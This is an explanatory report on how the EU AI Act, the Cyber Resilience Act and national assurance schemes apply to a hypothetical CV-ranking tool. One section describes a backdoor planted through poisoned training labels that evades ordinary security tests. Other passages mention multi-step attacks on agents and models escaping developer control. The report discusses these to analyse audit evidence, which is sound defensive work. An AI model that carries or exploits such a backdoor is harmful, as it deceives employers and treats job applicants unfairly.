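Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself when, for example, the standards organisations miss their deadline or their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Commission must also have no expectation that a reference to a suitable standard will be published in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have missed deadlines, but as long as their drafts keep progressing, the Commission may find it hard to argue that this second condition is met.

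Common specifications give providers the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They also put more pressure on providers to follow them, because Article 41 requires those who don't to justify that their own solution is at least equivalent. For hiring tools, the Commission could use common specifications to set a maximum gap in error rates and a minimum sample size, and leave the rest to the standards. Member states' representatives vote on such rules, so the decision would have more democratic backing than one made by a private committee or by the provider. But the Commission would need largely the same experts whose time JTC 21 already struggles to get, and a badly chosen number would apply throughout the EU.

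In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 regulation on European standards. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, traces the reform to uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, their slow adaptation to software, and problems with access and common specifications. The proposal would add requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, make standards easier to access, and create a Chief Standardisation Officer and a centre of expertise. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal partly because it expects open-source communities to benefit.

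The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. The reform will probably come too late to change how JTC 21 writes its first set of AI standards, though it could affect how the committee revises them.

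## How does EU cybersecurity law apply to the same AI system?

No harmonised standard yet covers the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, because prEN 18282 is still a draft. Providers can instead show that they meet these requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software products, or by obtaining a European cybersecurity certificate under the Cybersecurity Act. Legislators wrote both laws for technology in general, so it is doubtful how far they cover attacks that only AI systems face.

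### What Article 15 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must also address data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err, along with three other weaknesses specific to AI:

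- **Model poisoning:** someone tampers with a pre-trained component, such as the language model on which the provider built its tool.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** an outsider gets the model to reveal details of people in the training data.
- **Model flaws:** the model has some other weakness that an attacker can use.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) also lists data poisoning and model poisoning as separate risks, so an auditor should ask for evidence on each.

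The words "where appropriate" give the provider some discretion over which measures to adopt. The provider of a fixed points table for scoring CVs does not need to guard against poisoned training data, because the table is not trained on data. A provider whose tool retrains on new applications would struggle to justify leaving out that protection.

Under Recital 76, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers should also consider the underlying computer infrastructure. An attacker who steals an administrator's password could change an applicant's score without altering the model.

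*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 15 is broad enough to cover many attacks on AI agents, but that its list of attacks is poorly suited to agents. The list concerns tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points. It does not describe attacks in which someone gets an agent to carry out a harmful plan through a series of individually harmless steps. If the ranking tool could also email applicants and book interviews, the provider would have to look for such attacks as part of its risk management, which covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

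### Three conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers "products with digital elements". These are, broadly, hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Under Article 12(1), the law deems a high-risk AI system within its scope to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

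1. The product has the security properties in Part I of Annex I. For example, it must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and it must protect data from unauthorised access.
2. The manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as Part II of Annex I requires. It must list the product's software components, test security regularly and fix weaknesses without delay.
3. The EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates that the product achieves the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

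In 2026 the European Union added a matching rule to the AI Act, Article 42(3), which refers to these conditions. According to recital 19 of the amendments, the aim was to make the link between the two laws more visible without changing it.

### Whose assessment procedure applies?

A provider normally follows only the AI Act's procedure, which also covers the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. It draws up one declaration of conformity and one set of technical documentation for both laws. It can also include the cybersecurity risk assessment in its risk assessment for the AI Act. If the AI Act requires a notified body, that body may also assess compliance with the security requirements, provided the authorities have checked its competence and independence under the Cyber Resilience Act.

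Article 12(3) of the Cyber Resilience Act makes an exception for "important" and "critical" products. Annex III lists the important ones in two classes. Class I includes browsers, password managers and network management systems, while class II includes firewalls. Critical products, such as smartcards, are in Annex IV. The exception keeps the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure for the security requirements and leaves everything else to internal control under the AI Act. Many of these products need an outside security assessment, and without the exception a manufacturer could avoid it by adding high-risk AI and using internal control.

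#### The ranking tool

If the retail chain installs the ranking tool on its own computers, the tool is a software product under the Cyber Resilience Act. It is not on either list, so its provider itself assesses whether the tool meets the security requirements, as part of internal control.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product counts as important only if its core function matches a listed category. The phrase "processing of personal data" appears in the criteria for drawing up that list, so hiring software is not important merely because it processes such data. Building a password manager into the software would not change its class either.

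The answer may differ if recruiters use the tool only through a website. Recital 12 places software as a service under NIS2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of organisations, so a purely online tool probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Its provider could not then use Article 12 and would have to show directly that the tool meets Article 15. If recruiters instead install an app that sends CVs to the provider's servers for scoring, the servers' software counts as part of the product, because the app could not work without it. Two providers using the same model, with the same risk of poisoning, could therefore face different rules.

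An auditor of an online tool may receive documents that the provider wrote for NIS2, which applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers. These documents can show how the provider protects the servers that hold its training data. Neither Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act nor Article 42 of the AI Act makes them proof that the tool itself meets Article 15 of the AI Act.

#### A network manager for a water company

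A hypothetical example of an important product is software that manages a water company's data network. Its AI detects failing connections and reroutes the signals that close valves, so that a lost signal does not cause a pipe to burst. The software would probably be high-risk under Annex III, point 2 of the AI Act, as a safety component in the supply of water. It would also be an important product in class I, because it is a network management system.

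Internal control applies to the AI Act's requirements other than cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, the manufacturer can avoid a notified body only if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards, common specifications or a European certification scheme at the assurance level "substantial" or higher. Otherwise, it must have a notified body either examine the product's design or approve and monitor its quality system.

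| Product | Security requirements | Other AI Act requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking tool installed by the chain | Internal control under the AI Act | Internal control |
| Ranking tool used only through a website | Internal control, probably against Article 15 alone | Internal control |
| Water network manager, suitable standards fully applied | Internal control under the AI Act | Internal control |
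| Water network manager, no such standards applied | Notified body under the Cyber Resilience Act | Internal control |

A firewall that uses AI is in the stricter class II, but this question will rarely arise for it. Recital 55 of the AI Act does not count components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure, so the firewall would usually not be high-risk.

### Can a secure product have a poisoned model?

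Suppose a contractor labels as "suitable" every CV that contains a certain phrase, and the provider trains the ranking tool on these labels. The tool encrypts stored CVs, requires a secure login and accepts only digitally signed updates. A security company spends two weeks trying to break in and fails. All this evidence is accurate, but the tool still has a backdoor, and the signed updates ensure that the chain receives the poisoned model unaltered.

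The table shows how far some of the requirements in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act would help.

| Requirement | Effect on data poisoning |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities | Helps only after someone has found the backdoor |
| Protection from unauthorised access | Keeps outsiders away from data in the tool, but does not stop a contractor who has permission to label CVs |
| Protection of data and programs against manipulation | Covers tampering with the installed tool, but not clearly tampering before training |
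| List of software components | May name the purchased language model, but need not describe its training data |
| Regular security tests | Help if the tests include attacks on AI |
| An appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks | Covers poisoning if the provider recognises it as a risk |

#### The case for a loophole

A provider could argue that it doesn't need to supply evidence on poisoning because Annex I does not mention training data or AI models. The rule against manipulation covers changes to data and programs "not authorised by the user". The user here is the retail chain, which has no say in which CVs the provider uses for training.

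The provider could also argue that its training systems are not part of the product. According to recital 11, the Cyber Resilience Act does not require measures to secure a manufacturer's whole network. Guidance published by the European Commission in July 2026 excludes a manufacturer's internal systems from the remote data processing that counts as part of a product, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). One example is the automated pipeline that builds and tests the manufacturer's software, and a system for training models looks similar. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, describes the guidance as non-binding but likely to influence authorities and notified bodies.

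Even the third condition appears easy to meet on paper. Annex V of the Cyber Resilience Act lists what the declaration must contain, including the product's name, a statement of conformity and any standards the manufacturer used. It does not require test results or a separate statement on data poisoning.

#### The case against it

The third condition requires the level of protection in Article 15 of the AI Act. This condition would be redundant if meeting Annex I were always enough. Article 15 names data poisoning, so a provider that has no evidence on a relevant poisoning risk has not demonstrated the required protection, even if its other security measures, such as password protection, are strong.

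The recitals of both laws support this reading. Under Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the cybersecurity risk assessment should consider "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". Recital 77 of the AI Act has almost the same wording. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes Recital 77 in its guiding questions for hiring tools. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

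Even if training systems are not part of the product, Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to assess risks during planning, design, development and production, and training the model is part of development. The manufacturer must also exercise due diligence when it integrates components from other companies, which would include a language model supplied with the tool.

The case against a loophole is therefore stronger, but the law leaves unclear whether a declaration that omitted poisoning could still count for the rest of Article 15. Recital 51 suggests it could, because a system complies "in so far as" the declaration covers the requirements. Article 12(1) has no such wording and seems to require the full level of protection before the provider gets any benefit. On either reading, the provider would still have to prove separately that the system deals with poisoning.

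#### What an auditor should ask for

The ranking tool's provider signs the declaration without an outside check, so an auditor should trace the claim in it back to the supporting evidence. The risk assessment should cover who could tamper with the data or the purchased model. For each risk, the documentation should include a defence and a test result, such as the share of planted records that a filter caught. If the only test documented is a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system, the auditor should record that the provider has no evidence on poisoning.

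The retail chain can also ask for the risk assessment and test results before it buys the tool, and could make the contract depend on seeing them. Member states generally cannot add their own cybersecurity requirements for selling products that comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, but recital 13 confirms that any buyer may set stricter requirements for its own purchases.

### What a secure system still has to prove

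Article 12 does not change the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness, risk management, data quality, bias, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight or the quality management system.

Cybersecurity is hard to distinguish from robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) concludes that both require resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and feedback loops, while Article 15(5) covers attacks.

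Suppose the ranking tool retrains on recruiters' choices and gradually starts to favour one college. If recruiters kept choosing from the tool's shortlists, the cause is a feedback loop, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not help the provider. If applicants submitted hundreds of fake CVs to produce the same effect, the cause is data poisoning. The provider may not know which it is when it first notices the change, so it needs to monitor for both.

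### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

Article 42(2) of the AI Act gives providers another way to show compliance. The law presumes that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from a European scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, and the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers, so a certificate for the tool's login system would not show compliance for its training data.

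The Cyber Resilience Act names the EUCC scheme, which the Commission set up in 2024. It builds on the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of hardware and software. The developer describes the threats and the product's defences, and an evaluator then checks the product against that description. EUCC is not specific to AI, but a software company could in principle have an AI product certified under it. The certificate would help with data poisoning only if the description included that threat and the evaluator could test for it.

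The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has also worked on schemes for cloud services, 5G networks and digital identity wallets. None of these, and apparently no other European scheme, is designed for the weaknesses of AI models. Article 42(2) is therefore of little use for the ranking tool at present.

The Commission's proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, published on 20 January 2026 along with changes to NIS2, could speed up new certification schemes. Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act* reports that it would simplify certification and normally allow 12 months to develop a scheme. The revision was still under negotiation at the end of November 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported that member states had dropped the idea of naming whole countries as cybersecurity risks, although Chinese suppliers such as Huawei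 could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure.

Even if the new rules took effect in January 2027 and work on an AI scheme began at once, a 12-month schedule would end in January 2028. By then, the high-risk rules would have applied to the ranking tool for a month.

### Dates and the first security standard

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
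| 11 December 2026 | Target date for member states to have enough notified bodies under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 11 December 2027 | Most of the Cyber Resilience Act, including Article 12 |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties already apply, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. According to Jones Day, they include a 24-hour deadline and cover products sold before December 2027. If the ranking tool's provider learned that an applicant had used a hidden phrase to get onto a shortlist, it would probably have to report this, because a backdoor seems to count as a vulnerability under the Act. The Act's definition includes any flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit.

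The law firm Hannes Snellman says Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for the ranking tool. Article 42(3) of the AI Act might let a provider that already meets the three conditions benefit earlier, but it is unclear whether the provider can issue a valid declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act before that law's main requirements apply. A provider that first sells its tool in those nine days should therefore be ready to show directly that the tool meets Article 15 of the AI Act.

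Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The first one appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The standard sets out general principles for managing a product's cybersecurity from design to decommissioning, and more than 30 others are in preparation. The announcement does not mention a reference in the Official Journal, so the standard probably gives no presumption of conformity yet.

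*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 of the planned standards, which cover product categories such as browsers, firewalls and routers. For security problems specific to AI, it refers to prEN 18282 instead. The product standards could help the ranking tool's provider secure its software, but the provider will probably need prEN 18282 or its own tests to show that it has dealt with data poisoning.

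## What do national assurance schemes check, and who runs them?

Most of the European standards for high-risk AI are unfinished, but a provider that wants outside evidence about its product can already use a national assurance scheme. None of these schemes replaces the AI Act's conformity assessment. They differ most in what the assessor examines, which may be the AI system, the organisation behind it or the people who carry out audits.

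| Scheme | Who runs it | Binding? | What it checks | Evidence | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: national framework for AI in government | Federal, state and territory governments | Only where a government makes its own rules compulsory | Government AI projects | Mainly documented self-assessments of risk | No certificate |
| United Kingdom: third-party assurance roadmap | Science ministry, with a consortium | No | Auditors | Skills and competences, still under discussion | Nothing yet |
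| Singapore: AI assurance sandbox | AI Verify Foundation and the government agency IMDA | No | Applications built on generative AI | Technical tests by a specialist firm | Test results |
| Singapore: tester accreditation | AI Verify Foundation | No | Testing firms | Proof of technical ability | A place on a list of accredited testers |
| Germany: AIC4 | Federal Office for Information Security writes the criteria, private auditors apply them | No | AI cloud services and the controls around them | An independent auditor's examination | An auditor's report |
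| Germany: MISSION KI | VDE and its project partners | No | AI systems below the high-risk threshold | A structured evaluation | An assessment of the system's quality |
| Malta: technology recognition | Malta Digital Innovation Authority | No, unless another authority requires it | Controls around a digital product | From self-assessment to a full audit | Acknowledgement, mark of credit or certificate |
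| France: AI process certification | LNE, the national testing laboratory | No | How an organisation builds and maintains AI | An audit on site | A certificate, with yearly follow-up audits |
| Illinois: SB 315 | The state, with private auditors | Yes, from 2028 | Whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks | A yearly independent audit | An audit report, subject to publication rules |

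Only Singapore's sandbox appears to publish a running total, which was 30 applications in May 2026. For some other schemes, the public can find individual certificates and clients' names but apparently no totals, so it is hard to tell what share of the market they reach.

Kim and colleagues reviewed existing assurance frameworks and found that few cover both how people develop a system and what results it produces. Most national schemes also concentrate on one or the other.

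### France: certifying how a company builds AI

The French laboratory LNE certifies four processes, which its *Certification of processes for AI* defines as design (turning a need into specifications), development (building a version that is ready for evaluation), evaluation (checking that version against the specifications) and maintenance after release. The certificate is voluntary and open to developers of any system that uses machine learning.

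An LNE auditor first examines the application, then visits the company and lists any requirements it fails to meet. A committee then decides whether to certify it. LNE audits certified companies again after 12 and 24 months, and they need a renewal audit after three years. Internal control under the AI Act involves no such visits.

Delaborde (2023), in *AI Processes Certification*, sets out the evidence LNE expects. She heads the laboratory's department for evaluating AI systems. If the ranking tool's provider applied, it would have to:

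- agree acceptance criteria with its customer, such as the share of suitable applicants the tool may miss
- check whether the training CVs are representative and whether the people who labelled them did so well
- document its test method and measures, and look for possible biases
- test the tool under real operating conditions
- keep the roles of developing and evaluating the tool separate.

The AI Act's Annex VI does not require this separation of roles, so on that point a French certificate is the stronger evidence.

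Delaborde argues for certifying processes because certifying products is still difficult. Test methods are lacking or expensive, and every sector needs different ones. The same process requirements can apply to an inspection robot and a hiring tool, and they remain relevant when the provider releases a new version.

As with any check on an organisation, a provider can pass and still sell a tool that ranks women lower, for example if it and its customer agreed on lenient criteria. Delaborde says the certificate is "not meant to certify the AI product itself". LNE's website is less precise, presenting the certificate as an answer to buyers' need for "confidence in the performance of the systems they acquire". A buyer who wants that confidence should ask for the product sheet, in which certified developers describe a system's performance and limits.

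LNE's known clients took the process seriously. DataLab Group's *Responsible and Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports that the data laboratory of the bank Crédit Agricole obtained its certificate in February 2023 after a year's work. The first certificate went to the consultancy Axionable, whose chairman expected binding European rules within two or three years and wanted to prepare, according to ActuIA's *Axionable obtient la première certification « Intelligence artificielle » du LNE*. ActuIA also reports that Axionable belonged to the working group that wrote the requirements, along with Orange, Thales and Schneider Electric. Axionable is hardly a typical AI developer, since it helped write the standard and then volunteered for an audit.

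### Germany and Malta: methods from accounting

Accountants also examine things other than financial accounts, often under ISAE 3000, an international standard for planning the work, collecting evidence and reporting a conclusion. The auditor can give "reasonable assurance", which is a high but not absolute level of confidence, or "limited assurance", which requires less work. ISAE 3000 contains no requirements for AI, so the criteria have to come from another source.

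In Germany, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British standards company with the same abbreviation) supplies criteria for AI services that run in the cloud. Its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets a minimum level of security for services based on standard machine learning methods. According to the German BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the criteria also cover performance, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias, from development to operation.

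AIC4 supplements C5, the office's general catalogue for cloud security. According to the consultancy Rödl (2025), cloud providers prove that they comply with C5 through an independent auditor's report under ISAE 3000. AIC4 audits presumably work the same way. If recruiters used the ranking tool through a website, its provider could commission such a report.

This arrangement lets a public authority write the criteria while private firms do the audits, so the state does not need its own AI auditors. Cloud customers who already read C5 reports will also find the format familiar. KPMG, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in such work, promotes AIC4 as a way for cloud providers to demonstrate security and good governance under the AI Act.

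AIC4's weakness is its age, since the office published it in February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act and well before chatbots became popular. C5 received a new edition in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5)* (2026). The office has also written newer AI catalogues for finance and public administration. The finance catalogue turns the AI Act's requirements into test criteria for banks, according to usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*. Neither of these newer catalogues was designed for hiring systems such as the ranking tool.

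#### Malta's four levels

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority announced what it called the world's first national AI certification programme in its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019). Its current scheme covers digital products in general, with AI as one of several fields. The OECD's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* entry lists the scheme as active and non-binding.

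The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (2023) describes four levels of assessment.

| Level | Who assesses | Method | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The applicant | Self-assessment tool | Acknowledgement |
| 1 | Usually a technical expert | Reviews during a sandbox programme | Mark of credit |
| 2 | A technical expert | Interviews and examination of evidence | Mark of credit |
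| 3 | A systems auditor | Reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000 | Certificate |

The authority must approve the experts and auditors, and it makes the final decision on recognition. The applicant supplies a "blueprint" of the product that covers its purpose, architecture, data flows, tests and known limitations.

Assessors may check only whether a control exists and is well designed, or they may also check whether it works in practice. For example, if a rule requires two people to grade every CV in the training data, assessors can do the first check by reading the rule, but to see whether it works they need a sample of graded CVs from several months.

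A mark of credit may cover little. In April 2026 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority gave one to Malta's environment ministry for an AI pilot project on utilities. *Mark of Credit* (2026) reports that the ministry had completed a level 1 assessment of data privacy and security, change management, organisational structures, and alignment with Malta's ethical AI framework. The authority decided that any problems were minor or non-critical, but the document does not list them or give figures for the system's accuracy. The authority adds that the mark is not a licence or an approval to operate.

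The cover gives the period of validity as the calendar year 2026, but the letter inside, dated 16 April, grants one year from the date of issue. The ministry must display a link to the mark on its website, where most readers will probably see only that a public authority has recognised the project.

The levels allow a small company to start with a cheap assessment and move up as its product becomes more important. However, the results are hard to compare, because providers choose one to five categories of controls and the authority can add or remove requirements for an individual product. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* page lists the categories as accountability, availability, confidentiality, integrity and privacy, which come from information security. A provider could apparently get the ranking tool certified on confidentiality alone,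 and that certificate would not show whether the tool treats applicants with foreign-sounding names fairly.

### Singapore: testing the finished application

Singapore's approach is closest to what many people think of as testing an AI system. The government agency IMDA worked with companies such as Google, Microsoft and the bank DBS to develop a testing toolkit called AI Verify, and released it for an international pilot in May 2022. According to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, more than 50 companies showed interest. IMDA then set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop the tools as open-source software, which anyone can inspect and use.

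In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA began pairing companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. After a pilot with 17 companies and 16 testing firms, they turned the programme into a permanent sandbox. The foundation specifies that the sandbox covers applications, not the general-purpose models they run on. This suits a tool such as the CV ranker, because a language model that performs well in general may still judge CVs badly.

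Participants start with four risks that the AI Verify Foundation considers common to such applications: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to manipulate the model. They then add risks that depend on the use, such as unfair treatment of customers or employees and a lack of human oversight. The provider of a hiring tool would therefore need to add discrimination to the list, or rely on its tester to suggest it.

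AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 places worldwide. The total seems to include the pilot, since the latest group had 13 projects. Two of the 13 concerned recruitment. The testing firm Asenion examined an AI agent that supports hiring, and the firm AIDX tested how well the job site Jobstreet uses a language model to match people with jobs.

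Supporters can point out that the testers ran real products instead of only reading documents, and that their experience helps shape future test standards. The foundation also hopes to create a market for testing firms. Europe will need such a market too if outside audits become common.

However, the sandbox has no common pass mark, and participants decide with their testers what to examine, so two hiring tools could both have completed it after very different tests. Thirty applications in well over a year is also a small number, and the companies volunteered them, so the results cannot show how good hiring tools are in general.

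#### A German standard for low-risk systems

MISSION KI, a German project, also evaluates individual systems, but only those below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. Its partners presented a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal on 26 November 2025, according to *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) by VDE, a German association of electrical engineers that also tests products. The project is based on the EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, according to the OECD's *MISSION KI*.

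The ranking tool is high-risk, so it falls outside the standard, but the standard could cover a program that only schedules interviews. The AI Act imposes few duties on such programs, and a voluntary standard lets careful providers distinguish themselves. VDE also expects companies that consider legal and customer requirements from the start to reach the market sooner.

The organisations that wrote the standard have an interest in its success. VDE wrote it with PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS (VDE, 2025). Most of them work in testing or consulting, and VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) already offers companies help with evaluations against the standard. Testers know which checks are practical, but they also gain if the standard creates more work for them. Publishing how many systems fail would help show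 that the evaluations are strict.

### The United Kingdom: building a profession of auditors

The British government wants private firms to assess AI systems and issue certificates for them, and is trying to make sure they do this well. It does not assess or certify systems itself. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, concerns independent assurance firms and leaves out companies' internal checks, as the trade association techUK confirms in *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025).

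The roadmap contains four immediate actions, which techUK's *One year on* (2026) lists:

1. Bring together a consortium to make AI assurance a profession.
2. Describe the skills and competences that assurers need.
3. Establish good practice on the information that companies should give their assurers.
4. Launch a fund for new assurance methods.

The third action addresses one of the most common practical problems in audits. An assessor who receives only the ranking tool's scores can test for differences between men and women, but cannot tell whether the training data cause those differences.

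The accountants' institute ICAEW reported in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that the government had considered three models for assuring quality: approving individual auditors, their methods or the firms that employ them. The early work concentrates on individuals. BCS, the professional body for computing, now chairs the consortium. Its *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* welcomes the plan for a profession with its own code of ethics.

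By the summer of 2026 the members had divided the work. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes BCS as responsible for professional standards and techUK as leading an industry advisory group. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute work on measurement. Separately, UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

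The case for this policy is that buyers can't judge an auditor's competence any better than they can judge an AI system. If anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, buyers will struggle to tell a cheap, superficial audit from a good one. Qualified auditors could also work across many sectors and adapt their tests as technology changes, without waiting for a new law.

But a qualified auditor still needs criteria to audit against. An exam can test whether someone knows how to calculate a selection-rate ratio, but it does not establish which ratio a hiring tool should reach. The British policy also does not require anyone to hire an auditor. A year after the roadmap, the provider of a ranking tool still could not get a recognised British certificate for it under this policy.

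Singapore is adding a similar check on testers. Its AI Tester Accreditation Programme, announced in May 2026, will recognise competent firms and help companies find them. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported a planned launch in the third quarter of 2026. Because the foundation also runs the sandbox, it will have seen some of the firms at work before it accredits them, while Britain will have much less evidence of that kind when it judges its first professionals.

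### Australia: rules for the government's own AI

Australia's governments use assurance to control their own AI projects. In June 2024 the federal, state and territory governments published a common framework based on the country's eight AI ethics principles. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) sets out five foundations: governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement.

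The framework leaves detailed rules to each government, so how far it binds an agency depends on which government the agency belongs to. New South Wales had already made its own framework compulsory in 2022, the first government in the world to do so, according to the national document. The Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard supplies much of the detail for federal agencies.

A project team normally starts by assessing its own risks. It should repeat this assessment when the project moves to a new phase, for example from testing to deployment. For high-risk uses, governments should consider an internal or external review body. They should also consider asking suppliers for proof of performance testing throughout a system's life. A public hospital that bought the ranking tool could use its contract to obtain test results that the provider would otherwise not share.

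The ministers responsible argue that public trust in AI is low and that governments should set an example. They prefer general principles because each government has different laws and services. A state is also well placed to impose such checks on itself, since it needs no new law for private companies and can stop a project that fails.

The main objection is that the team assessing a project's risks is the same team that wants to launch it, and the framework only suggests outside review. The public may also find it hard to tell whether a check was thorough, because there is no certificate or common test result to ask for. The framework does not cover private employers.

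### Illinois: a compulsory audit of the developer

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the developers of the most advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

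From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires "large frontier developers" to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer is a company that develops frontier models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover matters such as risk assessment, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its own models.

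According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), harm counts as catastrophic if a model contributes materially to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons, carrying out attacks autonomously or escaping its developer's control. An independent auditor checks once a year whether the company complies.

The Illinois law governs auditor access, reporting and the publication of results. It also sets standards for auditors' expertise and bars financial conflicts of interest, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

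#### How this differs from an audit of one application

Suppose the ranking tool runs on a model from a company that has to comply with SB 315. In its framework, the company promises that before each release, staff will test whether the new model can help with biological weapons. The Illinois auditor would look for records of those tests and report a problem if staff had skipped them for any model.

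The auditor would have no reason to test the model with CVs, because discrimination in hiring is not a catastrophic risk under the law and the company that made the model may not know that someone uses it to rank applicants. An audit of the application would focus on that use and examine how the tool treats applicants. A retail chain should therefore not accept "our AI supplier passed its Illinois audit" as evidence about a hiring tool.

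#### Are companies marking their own homework?

Supporters of the law consider it an improvement on self-reporting. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but the law firm Akerman finds no clear mechanism in either state for verifying that developers follow them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a broader move from disclosure to independent verification.

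The main objection is that the company writes the standard the auditor judges it by. If one developer promises to test every model and another promises to test only "where appropriate", both can pass, but the first is more likely to fail. Developers may therefore promise less the next year to avoid a bad audit.

Akerman compares the law with American securities rules, which require companies to disclose information and leave investors to judge it. On this view, a weak framework is embarrassing because the public can read it. Disclosure will work only if customers, journalists or other authorities compare the frameworks and react. The law does not give injured people a right to sue under it, and it exempts some information from requests by the public.

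Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and called it one of the strongest laws of its kind. OpenAI's support suggests that the audits are feasible for a large developer, but it could also mean that the company does not expect them to be very demanding.

### Should audits be voluntary or compulsory?

Voluntary schemes attract companies that are already careful, so their certificates can be very useful to buyers. Suppose that 30 of 100 hiring tools are well tested, and that 20 of those 30 and 2 of the other 70 get a voluntary certificate. A buyer who picks any tool at random has a 30% chance of getting a well-tested one, while a buyer who picks a certified tool has a 91% chance (20 out of 22).

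The scheme does much less for job applicants, who do not choose the tool. Of the 78 tools without a certificate, 68 are poorly tested, and their providers have no reason to seek one because they would probably fail. A voluntary scheme can protect applicants only if employers stop buying uncertified tools.

Defenders of voluntary schemes expect market pressure to bring this about. According to techUK, investors already ask for assurance evidence, insurers take it into account and some buyers write AI governance into their contracts. Such pressure may work when a bad system harms the buyer. A retail chain with plenty of applicants may hardly notice that its hiring tool overlooks good ones, so it has less reason to insist on a certificate.

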